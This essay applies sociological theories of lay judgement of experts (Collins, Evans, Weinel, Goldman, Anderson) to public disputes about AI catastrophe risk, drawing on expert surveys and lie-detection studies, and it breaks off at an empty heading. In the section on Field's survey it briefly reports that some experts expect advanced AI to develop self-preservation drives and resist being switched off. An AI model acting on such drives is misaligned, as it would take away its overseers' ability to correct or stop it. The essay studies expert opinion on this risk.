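# Ubiquitous and Local Discrimination: How Laypeople Judge Experts on AI Risk

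## What are ubiquitous and local discrimination?

Ubiquitous discrimination and local discrimination are two ways people without technical knowledge judge people who have it. The names come from Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, who have worked since the late 1990s on a theory of what expertise is and who has it. Ubiquitous discrimination relies on the ordinary social sense that any competent member of a society has, and that stops most people from handing their savings to a stranger. Local discrimination is the same kind of judgement, improved by firsthand experience of the people or institution being judged. "Discrimination" is used here in its older sense of telling things apart, not in the sense of prejudice.

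*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) starts from the problem that governments and citizens have to make some decisions before scientists agree, such as whether to eat British beef or accept a new kind of aircraft fuel. They have to choose whom to believe, often without being able to follow the technical argument. The real experts become easy to identify once one side has won. Sociologists of science had become very good at describing how some people come to be labelled experts, but Collins and Evans thought these descriptions didn't help when people had to decide whom to believe. They proposed treating expertise as something real that a person has or lacks regardless of the label.

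### Expertise and the ability to judge it

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and Evans describe expertise as chiefly tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot explain. They arrange the kinds of expertise around it in a chart they call a periodic table. A newcomer picks up tacit knowledge by spending a long time among practitioners, not from books and papers. An outsider reading a scientific literature cannot tell which papers the specialists take seriously and which they ignore, because nobody publishes that information.

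Experience alone does not make someone an expert. Collins and Evans point out that a person can have huge experience of lying in bed in the morning without being an expert at it, because anybody could master it at once. In his fieldwork with physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, Collins learned to discuss the subject with them without doing the physics himself. He and Evans call that fluency interactional expertise, and the ability to do the work contributory expertise. Collins reports that he failed completely to become fluent in another field, amorphous semiconductors.

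If experience separates experts from laypeople, many scientists are laypeople on questions outside their specialty. A prize-winning chemistry professor, for example, is a layperson on gravitational waves. In an esoteric science, the people qualified to settle a disputed point are those who have done the relevant experiments or worked on the relevant theory, and there may be only a dozen of them.

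Meta-expertise is the ability to judge experts or their claims, as opposed to the ability to do what they do. The periodic table of expertises lists five kinds. Three require some technical grasp of the field, as when one specialist reviews another's paper. The other two, ubiquitous and local discrimination, require none. People who use them draw conclusions about a technical matter from what they know of the experts and their social world. Collins and Evans call this transmuted expertise, because it turns social knowledge into a technical judgment. For example, most depositors could not assess a balance sheet, but they know that their money is safer with a bank than with a stranger, and they have some sense of when to join a run on the bank. Collins claims only that such judgments are more reliable than a coin toss.

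A 2008 review in American Scientist objected that Collins and Evans's scheme confuses expertise with commonplace competence, such as speaking one's first language. The objection seems fair as far as the word "expertise" goes, but Collins and Evans distinguish strictly between what everybody can do and what a few people have learned. For example, Brian Wynne, another British sociologist, had studied apprentices in the radioactive materials industry who saw no need to learn the science of radioactivity and trusted their employer to keep them safe. Wynne credited them with social intelligence for this. Collins and Evans respond that if the same apprentices had bank accounts, they would deposit cheques without understanding economics and trust the bankers, so Wynne's description would fit that too, as it would for nearly everyone. The apprentices had local discrimination only if they had learned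 something about their particular employer that people elsewhere had not.

### The cues

A cue is an observable feature of a speaker or a statement that a listener takes as evidence of honesty or competence. The 2002 paper lists eight. Five concern the speaker: whether they belong to the right social networks, have the relevant experience, have made unreliable claims in the past, and seem to have integrity, and how they speak and behave. The other three concern the claim, and Collins and Evans hold that judging them takes only minimal scientific understanding. A listener can check whether the claim contradicts itself, whether it fits with the speaker's other claims, and whether it serves the speaker's interests suspiciously well. Their later table lists credentials and track record separately, as formal criteria.

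Collins and Evans don't weight the cues, and they say that the role of discrimination in technical decisions still has to be worked out. Some cues take more effort to use than others. A television viewer can take in a speaker's manner in half a minute, but judging someone by their past claims requires finding those claims and knowing which ones failed. Scientists use the same cues on one another. Collins and Evans quote the biologist Lewis Wolpert, who said he went to scientific meetings partly to form an opinion of the people in his field.

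Laypeople use at least one cue without prompting from sociologists. They trust speakers less when those speakers have a stake, meaning something to gain or lose if others believe the claim. In a March 2001 MORI poll in Britain, 65% of respondents said they would generally trust scientists to tell the truth, against 27% for business leaders and 17% for politicians. Other surveys of the time found that trust in a scientist dropped substantially when the question placed the scientist in government or industry. The polls don't show whether people reduced their trust by the right amount.

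### Three cases of ubiquitous discrimination

The best example of ubiquitous discrimination is the American Moon landing of 1969. Collins suggests asking a group of physical scientists why they reject the story that NASA staged it in a desert. They are likely to cite technical details such as the radio blackout when the capsule passed behind the Moon, the astronauts' high bounces in weak gravity, and the slow settling of the dust. These details can't settle the matter for anyone outside the team that controlled the spacecraft, because an organisation faking a landing could have faked them too. Even specialists who weren't directly involved could be unsure. When a Soviet cosmonaut made the first spacewalk in 1965, American astronauts seriously considered that it might be fake, although television had shown it.

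The social evidence is much stronger. A fake would have needed a great many people to keep quiet, and conspiracies of that size leak. The Soviet Union, as a Cold War rival, would have denounced the fraud if it had had any hint of one, and it did not. A listener who knows roughly how large organisations and bitter rivals behave can reach the right answer without knowing any physics. The listener considers how institutions would have acted if the story were false, rather than how the astronauts look or sound, which may be why this judgement is so much safer than the ones that follow.

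Cold fusion is a harder test, because the layperson had to disagree with a real expert. In 1989 the chemist Martin Fleischmann and a colleague announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a laboratory cell. Most scientists came to reject the claim, but Fleischmann went on believing it. By the end of the 1990s most reasonably literate people knew from the news that scientists had tried cold fusion and found that it didn't work.

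A layperson who trusted the best-qualified speaker would have reached the wrong answer about cold fusion. Fleischmann co-founded the field, was a Fellow of the Royal Society, and knew far more about cold fusion than nearly everybody who dismissed it. Laypeople had to ignore his credentials, and they could not follow the physics. But a newspaper reader could judge a social fact, whether the mainstream community had reached a consensus that, for practical purposes, even determined opponents could not overturn. Collins and Evans doubt that a highly qualified scientist from another planet could make this judgement, because the visitor would have the published papers for and against but would not have lived among the people who had stopped reading one side.

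Fleischmann acted properly as a scientist in holding on to his idea. Science honours people who stick with a scorned idea and are eventually proved right, perhaps after their death. Someone who has to act now is in a different position. Collins, in a Reuters Institute paper (2026), accepts that dissenters are sometimes right but argues that siding with one without privileged knowledge is a senseless gamble at long odds.

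The cold fusion example makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because laypeople judged it correctly once the dispute was over and newspapers had reported the outcome. While specialists still seriously disagree, there is no consensus to detect. Collins and Evans themselves point out that people at some distance from a science become certain about it sooner than those at its centre, because journals and broadcasters condense and simplify. A layperson who relies on the general impression can therefore think a question is settled while researchers are still arguing about it.

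In the flask case, the public saw the evidence directly. On 17 July 1984, in Leicestershire, the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran Britain's power stations, crashed a train at high speed into one of the steel flasks it used to transport spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived intact. Sir Walter Marshall, the Board's chairman, told television viewers, "If they're not convinced by this they won't be convinced by anything".

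Greenpeace experts pointed out flaws in the test. The Board had removed the rails beyond the point of impact, which might have pierced the flask, and the wheels of the wagon carrying it, which might have dug into the ground and made the blow worse. Collins later showed film of the crash to audiences of university staff and asked them to criticise it. Every time, they missed the features Greenpeace had noticed, although these were visible on the screen. Yet in Collins and Evans's account, the public seemed to have enough discrimination to find Marshall himself unconvincing, which Collins attributes partly to his baggy blue-grey suit and told-you-so air. Laypeople may therefore have judged Marshall better than they judged the experiment, but the claim that the public doubted him is an aside in the paper, with no survey to support it.

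A second crash in the same year shows how people judged a spectacle when there was no Marshall to distrust. On 1 December 1984 NASA and the US aviation authority flew a remotely controlled Boeing 720 into the ground in California to test a kerosene meant to prevent the usual fires. The aircraft burned, and newspapers and viewers concluded that the fuel had failed. Experts from ICI, which made the fuel, argued that a steel pylon had entered one of the engines, that the fire was less severe than it looked, and that some passengers could have escaped. The critics of the flask test also had a stake, since they came from an organisation that campaigned against nuclear power. A listener who dismissed every statement from a party with a stake would have missed the best technical criticism in both cases.

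### The farmers near Sellafield

The model for local discrimination is a community of hill sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. They live near the Sellafield nuclear complex, formerly called Windscale, which reprocesses spent fuel and dominates the local economy. Many of them had relatives or neighbours who worked there. In 1957 a reactor at the site caught fire, burned for days, and spread radioactive iodine and caesium over part of the Lake District. Nearby farmers had to pour away their milk for several weeks. In the early 1980s there were allegations of excess childhood leukaemia around the plant, and an official inquiry confirmed the excess but did not find the cause. The operators were later found to have misled the inquiry about their past discharges, whether or not they meant to. In 1984 Greenpeace accused them of contaminating beaches beyond the legal limit, and they were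 prosecuted.

Then, in May 1986, thunderstorms washed caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the same hills. Wynne interviewed the farmers at length about what followed and recounts it in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). Scientists and political leaders at first dismissed the fallout as negligible. On 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, confidently assuring farmers that the ban would last about three weeks. After three weeks it extended the ban indefinitely over a smaller area. About 150 of the roughly five hundred Cumbrian farms first restricted were still restricted three months later, and for years afterwards. Scientists advised the farmers to hold on to their lambs because the contamination would soon fall. Those who did found that it had not fallen, and that they had lost their compensation by not selling within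 the prescribed period.

The forecasts came from a model based on studies of caesium in alkaline clay, which binds it. The model was wrong for the fells because their soil is acid peat, where caesium stays mobile and passes from the soil into the grass and back into the sheep.

The farmers had two separate abilities, which readers of the case often confuse. The first was technical. They knew how hill sheep behave, and when scientists fenced sheep into small plots for an experiment, the farmers warned them that penned animals would lose condition and spoil the results. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) count this knowledge as expertise proper, which should have earned the farmers a place among the specialists. The second ability was local discrimination.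 Over the years the farmers had heard what the Sellafield authorities said and seen what happened afterward, and they had come to trust those authorities less than an outsider would. This required no knowledge of sheep or nuclear physics, only a long run of claims from the same speakers and outcomes the farmers could see for themselves.

The farmers' judgement was sound as a warning against relying on official assurances, and events in 1986 bore it out. It was less sound as an explanation of why the scientists were unreliable. Many farmers told Wynne that the scientists were conspiring with a government bent on ruining hill farming, but on Wynne's own account the scientists unwittingly applied the clay model to peat and kept believing it despite mounting evidence. They were overconfident and slow to admit a mistake, and the farmers, at least in part, mistook this incompetence for dishonesty.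 Distrust of Sellafield also couldn't establish where the caesium on a given hillside had come from, and Wynne found the farmers ambivalent about that question.

### Closer is better

Collins and Martin Weinel, a Cardiff colleague, ranked these forms of discrimination in 2011 by how close the judge is to the experts. In their ranking, ubiquitous discrimination is the least reliable. Local discrimination is somewhat better because the judge has seen more of the people concerned. The most reliable is domain-specific discrimination, which Collins and colleagues describe as the non-technical expertise that technical experts use to judge their peers.

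Specialists also rely on social judgments of each other, because checking the science doesn't always settle a dispute. Collins's work on gravitational waves shows why. Suppose one physicist claims to have detected the waves and a rival who repeats the experiment finds nothing. The first can always reply that the rival did it badly. Such experiments are difficult, and the only direct sign that somebody has done one well is getting the right result, which is what the two physicists disagree about. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress. Physicists usually escape it by considering each other's skill, reputation, background and laboratory.

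Joseph Weber, the pioneer of the field, shows how far this can go. Most of his colleagues had stopped believing his detections by about 1975. In 1996 he published a paper which, had others accepted it, could have led to a Nobel Prize. Collins asked a large sample of physicists in the field what they made of it and found that he was the only one who had read it. An outsider with a library card would have had no way of knowing that the paper did not count. (Social scientists who know how science is organised can sometimes detect such things from outside, as Weinel did when he examined President Thabo Mbeki's claim that the safety of an AIDS drug was still in dispute.)

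Collins and Weinel distrust ubiquitous discrimination because the people who use it have no access to the experts' social world. Tacit knowledge comes only through contact with the people who have it, so these listeners lack the background to weigh publications, qualifications or a track record properly. They can still go by appearance, but Collins and Weinel use Richard Nixon to show how unreliable that is. His dark jowls and tendency to sweat made him the standard example of a man from whom nobody would buy a used car. He was responsible for Watergate, so people who distrusted his face were right in that case, but he had the same face when he opened relations with China. Marshall, likewise, presumably wore the suit on many occasions when he was telling the truth. A person's looks and habitual bearing hardly change between honest and dishonest statements, so a listener who judges by them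 will believe or disbelieve everything the person says.

Consistency is a less superficial cue for judging experts, but it can also mislead. British journalists treat any change of position by a politician as a disgrace. David Cameron faced a short-lived and fair scandal when he cycled to work to show his concern for the environment and cameras caught his chauffeur-driven car following behind. But an expert who changes position because the evidence has changed looks just as inconsistent. The ministry scientists in Cumbria would have served the farmers better by changing their position sooner. Everyone has the capacity to judge experts, but many people misuse it. Astrologers still find customers, some citizens still think the Moon landings were faked, and a substantial part of the British public misjudged the scare over the MMR vaccine.

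Some philosophers, such as Elizabeth Anderson, are more hopeful. According to the Reuters Institute, she holds that laypeople need only a normal education and internet access to decide whom to trust on a scientific question. She recommends checking for conflicts of interest, plagiarism or fraud, misleading statistics, and experts who misrepresent their opponents. K. R. Harris replies that social media is full of charlatans who convincingly appear independent and open-minded, while real experts may refuse even to debate a creationist. The two views are perhaps closer than they sound. Most of Anderson's checks involve searching an expert's record rather than judging appearance, and Harris's charlatans fool people who look only at how they present themselves.

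Few people have met those who argue publicly about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so most listeners start at the unreliable end of Collins and Weinel's ranking. They must judge three groups of speakers. The heads of frontier labs (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general AI models) typically claim that AI will soon be enormously powerful, for good and possibly for ill, and that their own company can be trusted to build it. Safety researchers who warn of catastrophe, both inside and outside those companies, typically claim that nobody yet knows how to keep such systems under control. Prominent skeptics typically claim that the danger of catastrophe, or the pace of progress towards it, is overstated.

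## What can a judgement of the speaker show about a claim on AI risk?

A television viewer watching a lab head, a safety researcher or a skeptic can ask whether the speaker is honest, whether the speaker is competent, and whether the claim is true. An honest and competent speaker can still be wrong. Fleischmann was sincere and highly qualified, but cold fusion didn't work. The ministry scientists in Cumbria believed what they told the farmers, but their model was wrong for the soil. And a salesman who dodges every question about his commission may be selling a drug that works, because his commission doesn't change what the drug does in the patient's body.

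If a speaker is honest, a listener can infer that the speaker believes the claim. To infer that the claim is likely to be true, the listener also needs the speaker to be competent, because competent speakers' beliefs tend to be true. Ordinary social sense mostly helps people judge sincerity, so it is tempting for them to accept a claim without judging the speaker's competence.

### The novice and the two experts

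The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its standard form in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice hears two experts contradict each other and has to decide which to believe without first becoming an expert. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot check it and exoteric if they can. For example, a statement that the speaker's company sells AI is exoteric, while a statement about whether a machine far more capable than today's would accept an order to shut down is esoteric to nearly everybody.

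Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to judge between two experts. The novice can listen to the arguments each expert gives for his own view and against his rival's, and find out how many other experts take each side. He can see how people qualified to judge the two have assessed them, including by awarding them degrees and posts. He can also look for interests and biases, and check how often each expert has been right before.

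All of these have weaknesses, which Goldman discusses. A novice can't check an expert's premises, but he may notice that one expert keeps answering objections and the other doesn't. However, quick and fluent answers may only show that someone has practised debating. Goldman thought past record might be the novice's best evidence, because time can turn an esoteric statement, which only experts can check, into an exoteric one, which novices can check too. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can see whether it does. A prediction that AI will destroy humanity can't be used this way, because nobody would survive to confirm it, but the people who make such predictions also make smaller ones that can be checked.

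Elizabeth Anderson turned evidence of this kind into a procedure for citizens in 2011, using global warming as her main example. Citizens check speakers' honesty, including whether they have conflicts of interest, and rank them by training, from laypeople through scientists with doctorates in other subjects to the leading researchers in the field. They also check whether speakers argue responsibly, by submitting their work to peer review and not repeating a point after others have refuted it. Then they look for agreement among the remaining speakers.

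Anderson's ranking suits climate science, which has fairly clear boundaries. AI risk has two candidates for the relevant field: building large neural networks and studying how such networks could escape control. A researcher with ten years' experience in one can describe a researcher with ten years' experience in the other as a scientist from a neighbouring field.

Alexander Guerrero, another philosopher, argues that testimony needs more support when the expert has strategic reasons to mislead. A layperson can accept a stranger's directions to the station with very little support, but should want more before accepting a company's account of its own product. Guerrero's argument, however, gives no reason to think that the expert's claim is false.

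### How much a cue is worth

Probability theory has a standard measure of how strong a piece of evidence is. The likelihood ratio of a cue is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A listener starts with some odds on the hypothesis, meaning the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and multiplies them by the ratio:

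posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a speaker is lying, or odds of 1 to 4, and the speaker then pauses for a long time before answering. If liars pause like that three times as often as honest people, the odds triple to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. If honest people pause just as often as liars, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4, however striking the pause was. Nixon's jowls also had a ratio of 1, because he had them whether or not he was telling the truth.

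A cue can also be strong evidence about the speaker and weak evidence about the claim. Take a listener who gives a claim a 10% chance of being true before an expert asserts it. Assume that an honest expert asserts what he believes and that a dishonest one would assert the claim regardless. How far the listener should move depends on how sure he is of the expert's honesty, and also on how well experts in that field can tell true claims from false ones. With invented figures for two fields, the listener's new probability comes out like this:

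| How often experts believe such a claim | Listener thinks honesty is a coin toss | Listener is certain of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time if it is true, 5% if it is false | 17% | 68% |
| 60% of the time if it is true, 40% if it is false | 11% | 14% |

Learning that the expert is honest greatly shifts the probability of the claim in the reliable field, but shifts it by only three percentage points in the unreliable one. Guerrero's condition follows from the same arithmetic, because the more likely a speaker is to make a claim whether or not it is true, the closer the likelihood ratio of the assertion is to 1.

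Goldman uses this reasoning to work out when agreement among more experts adds evidence. If one expert would believe whatever another believes, true or false, then his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 for anyone who has already heard the other, so it adds no evidence. A guru and a thousand such followers therefore count as one opinion. The followers' agreement would add some evidence if they had some chance of noticing a mistake and leaving.

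The consensus against cold fusion was a very strong cue that the idea was wrong, because thousands of scientists with good reason to want cheap energy are much more likely to drop an idea if it is wrong than if it is right. There is no such cue for claims about AI risk.

### What AI researchers say about the risk

The largest recent evidence on expert opinion is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The details of the latest survey come from an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In December 2024, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five major conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies, about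 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, which drew 1,489 answers in total, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of the researchers in what is apparently the same survey said 1% or less. Two of these researchers picked at random could easily give answers that differ by a factor of twenty.

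The wording doesn't seem to explain the spread. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of the question in 2023 produced similar medians, three of 5% and one of 10%. Wording matters far more for dates. In the latest wave, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they didn't give the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation until 2098. Portfolio reports that the surveyors are not sure why the gap is so large. People whose answers to two such similar questions differ by 56 years probably don't have a settled forecast, and their estimates of extinction are unlikely to be much firmer. AI forecasting therefore looks more like the unreliable field in the table.

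The sample has problems as well. It probably includes few staff from frontier labs, because those companies now publish less at the venues the surveyors drew on. (This also makes it hard to explain the worried answers as a corporate plot.) The answers were more than 18 months old when the results came out, and nine in ten of those invited did not reply. The 2023 wave, which Grace reported with Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, was also criticised for its low response rate. Under Grace's online summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a commenter pointed to the 15% response rate and suggested that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have bothered to open the survey. Sandkühler and colleagues had checked for participation bias and found that most groups replied at similar rates. That is somewhat reassuring, but such a check can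 only compare people on what the surveyors already know about them, which does not include how worried the non-repliers were.

A public event at Harvard shows how large such an effect can be when people choose whether to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's mean answer to a slightly different version of the same question, asked before the event, was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers in 2023. The audience's median was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers. Two years had passed between the surveys, but a listener who took the audience's answers as a guide to expert opinion would still have been badly wrong.

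Headlines also mix up different questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, and showed them one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. The panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, though a financial loss alone is far from extinction. Saeri and colleagues also cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. A newspaper could report either figure as what experts think about AI catastrophe.

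### Why the experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) tried to find out why experts differ so widely on P(doom), slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. At the extremes, he cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Field used a language model to extract the main objections to worrying about AI from 42 interviews that another researcher had held with AI experts, and turned these objections into nine statements. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, and the 111 who responded rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

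The beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool under human control. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as more like an agent and expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Safety researchers rated the statement that people could always switch off a misbehaving system 1.29 on average, while academics rated it 2.93 and people in industry 2.71. The same groups averaged 1.57, 3.27 and 3.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated.

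The two clusters seem to disagree about what kind of thing an advanced AI would be, which is a deeper disagreement than one over numbers. An honest person could belong to either cluster, which matters for anyone trying to choose between the experts by their manner. The clusters also overlap more than their slogans suggest. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both.

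Field also asked how well people knew various technical terms, and found that the least worried knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, or had only heard the name. (The paper's summary gives the share who had heard of it as only 21%, which is inconsistent with that figure.) He concludes that some of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. He may be right, but the correlation could also arise because people who already find the danger plausible are the ones who read about it, just as people who think astrology is nonsense know less about astrology. The safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with the standard machine learning concepts.

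The sample can't support much more than this. Field wrote mostly to authors at one large conference, but also to about 100 doctoral students and about 20 of his own LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from his own fellowship in Cambridge. They made up about 9% of respondents, and each of their nine averages is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. The gap between them and everyone else is wide enough to be real, but seven people from around one fellowship may not represent safety researchers in general.

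### What a divided field can settle

Imperfect surveys can still refute some claims. In the latest AI Impacts wave, about 760 researchers gave a chance of 10% or more that AI would end in extinction or something like it. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thinks the risk is nil, these researchers make up nearly 4% of those invited. The claim that no serious expert believes AI could lead to such an outcome is therefore false on any reasonable meaning of "serious expert". It is also false that everyone who understands the technology expects a disaster, because about 730 researchers gave less than 10%.

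A listener can't learn from the survey which side is right. Nine in ten of the researchers invited didn't respond, so the median of everybody invited could be almost anything. A better survey wouldn't solve the problem, because researchers would probably be divided in much this way whether the danger was real but couldn't yet be demonstrated or was overstated but couldn't yet be ruled out. The division therefore has a likelihood ratio somewhere near 1. A listener can perhaps learn a little from the rise in the median from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. But researchers read the same news and talk to each other, so Goldman's point about followers applies to them as well.

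Hanania makes the same point as a warning to non-experts. He says that an expert consensus is generally safe to trust, but that the field's figures show no agreement on anything. A commenter replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of human extinction call for much the same policy, which is to reduce the chance a great deal. The commenter has a point, because people who agree that the risk isn't negligible may not need to settle its size before acting. They would still have to decide how much to give up to reduce it. Another commenter noted that some low estimates may already assume that governments will step in. If they do, they can't be used as a reason for governments to stay out.

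### Seeing a dispute that is not there

A layperson who tries to find out what experts think can also get it wrong. Collins and Weinel discuss two cases in which experts had largely settled a question but outsiders believed they hadn't.

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested at a news conference that the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR) might cause autism. According to Collins and Weinel, he had slight evidence connecting autism with measles virus in the gut and none about the combined vaccine, and he continued to recommend separate measles jabs. Population studies found no link, but many parents still refused the vaccine. Refusing was also tempting because a child whose classmates have all had the jab gets much of the protection without it.

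Collins and Weinel think the public could have judged this correctly without any medical knowledge, because only one side had any evidence. They mostly blame journalists, who wrongly presented the two sides as balanced. They also blame some fellow social scientists, who were so keen to defend parents against the medical establishment that they did not say the claim had no technical foundation. This is rather lenient on the public. It also weakens the case for ubiquitous discrimination, because it implies that people who know the experts only through the news can judge them only as well as journalists describe them.

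President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa had better access to advice than any newspaper reader. Doctors had used the drug AZT widely since 1994 to reduce the risk that pregnant women with HIV would infect their babies. In October 1999 Mbeki defended his government's decision not to provide it in public hospitals, citing a "huge volume of scientific literature" that he said showed the drug was dangerous. Texts critical of AZT did exist, some on websites and a few in journals, and some of their authors had scientific credentials.

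Weinel searched the medical databases and found a single peer-reviewed paper from the 1990s arguing that the risks of AZT outweighed its benefits. Hundreds of papers mentioned risks but said the benefits were greater for preventing transmission to babies. The lone paper came out in 1999 in a journal with little influence and a history of publishing fringe work, and it relied on research from the 1980s and early 1990s. Its main authors sympathised with the view that nobody had ever proved that HIV exists, and none of them had done substantial research on the virus. Scientists ignored the paper in all of their reviews of the drug's safety in 2000.

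Collins and Weinel accept that the critics of AZT might one day turn out to be right. But Mbeki had to decide in 1999, when specialists were no longer arguing about the drug, and they criticise him for treating the existence of qualified dissenters as proof of a live controversy. By that test nearly every question in science is controversial, because there are enough journals to keep publishing a dispute for generations after specialists have stopped arguing about it.

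So a listener who finds one professor who fears AI, or one who scoffs at the fear, has learned very little. The survey evidence is better than Mbeki's because it doesn't depend on who went looking. Its respondents came from the field's main conferences, and they divide about evenly around the 10% mark, whereas the AZT literature divided hundreds to one. Petitions are more like Mbeki's reading. Field mentions the May 2023 statement in which many prominent AI scientists called for making the risk of extinction a global priority. The signatures prove that eminent people take the danger seriously, but they don't show how many people read the statement and declined to sign.

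### How much credit to give lay judgement

Some scholars of argument think better of the layperson's cues than Collins and Weinel do. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who wrote a 1997 book on appeals to expert opinion, treats such an appeal as a reasonable but provisional argument. A listener may accept what an expert says until someone asks a question that the expert or his defenders can't answer. People who aren't scientists can ask the questions Walton suggests: whether the speaker is a real expert in the right field, what exactly he said, whether he is personally reliable, whether other experts agree, and whether the claim rests on evidence.

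Collins and Weinel reply that outsiders can ask these questions but lack the tacit knowledge to weigh the answers. This problem is worst in a real controversy, where both sides have the qualifications and the experience. They think successful lay judgements, like the one about the Moon landings, are rare, and say that lay judgements can be no more than the "best possible" in the circumstances.

Walton disagrees with Collins and Weinel partly because they have different listeners in mind. Walton is thinking of a patient who can ask the doctor another question and see how the doctor answers. Collins and Weinel are mostly thinking of people who learn about scientists from a distance and can't ask them anything. Most people who hear a lab head or a skeptic talk about AI can't question them either, so Walton's more hopeful view applies mainly to interviewers and members of parliament.

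Neither side's method shows much about a claim on AI risk itself. Experts are divided, and there are at least two answers to which field is the right one. Walton's question about personal reliability remains, and it is the one viewers most often try to answer from a speaker's manner.

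## Can listeners tell when an AI leader is evading or misleading them?

To test whether people can spot a liar by watching and listening, psychologists typically show volunteers short recordings of strangers, some lying and some telling the truth, and ask which are which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of such experiments, the oldest from 1941, with 24,483 judges in total. In the typical study, 41 judges each heard 16 people speak for about 52 seconds. The paper excluded studies in which the judges had training or a polygraph, or already knew the speaker. A television viewer who sees the head of an AI company in a news clip is in much the same position as the judges in the remaining studies.

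In most of the studies half the statements were lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges were right about 54% of the time. They recognised 61.34% of the truths but only 47.55% of the lies, partly because people tend to believe what they hear. According to Bond and DePaulo, the ability to tell lies from truths, measured against how much judges differ from one another, is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. But a viewer can't tell directly from the 54% figure how far to change his mind about a particular speaker.

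### What a suspicion is worth

Judges caught 47.55% of the lies but also wrongly flagged 38.66% of the truths, so the impression that someone is lying has a likelihood ratio of about 1.23 (47.55/38.66). Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a speaker is lying, or odds of 3 to 7. If the speaker seems to be lying, those odds rise by a factor of 1.23 and the probability rises to 34.5%. If the speaker seems sincere, the likelihood ratio is about 0.86 and the probability falls to 27%.

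| Chance of a lie before watching | After the speaker seems to be lying | After the speaker seems honest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 9% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 27% |
| 50% | 55% | 46% |
| 90% | 92% | 88% |

These ratios are averages, and the lies in experiments are often trivial. Critics of the research say that liars give themselves away more when they have something to lose. Bond and DePaulo found some support for this in studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed. Lies were slightly easier to tell from truths when speakers had an incentive, but the difference disappeared when they compared all the studies in the literature. Speakers with an incentive did look less honest. Among people who watched silent video, 54% believed speakers with no special incentive, and 47% believed speakers who had one. A lab head who badly wants to be believed may therefore look less honest on screen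 whether or not he is lying.

Some people might be much better than others at spotting deception. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the researchers O'Sullivan and Ekman found a minority of psychotherapists who quickly detect lies about feelings, and perceptive police officers who detect lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo disagree. They devised a method for estimating how people would score on an endlessly long test, because people can do well on a short one by luck. On a test of 16 statements, about 4 in every 100 people who guess will get 12 or more right. A viewer who remembers a few occasions when he saw through somebody is relying on an even smaller sample, and he has probably forgotten some of his failures.

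Familiarity with a speaker helps a little. In 21 comparisons, judges who had already seen the speaker were right 55.9% of the time, against 52.3% for judges who had not. If they identified lies and truths equally well, that would raise the likelihood ratio from about 1.09 to 1.27. This fits Collins and Weinel's ranking by closeness. Judges were also more inclined to believe familiar speakers. But seeing someone earlier on a recording gives much less familiarity than the years the Cumbrian farmers had spent near Sellafield.

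### Why manner gives so little away

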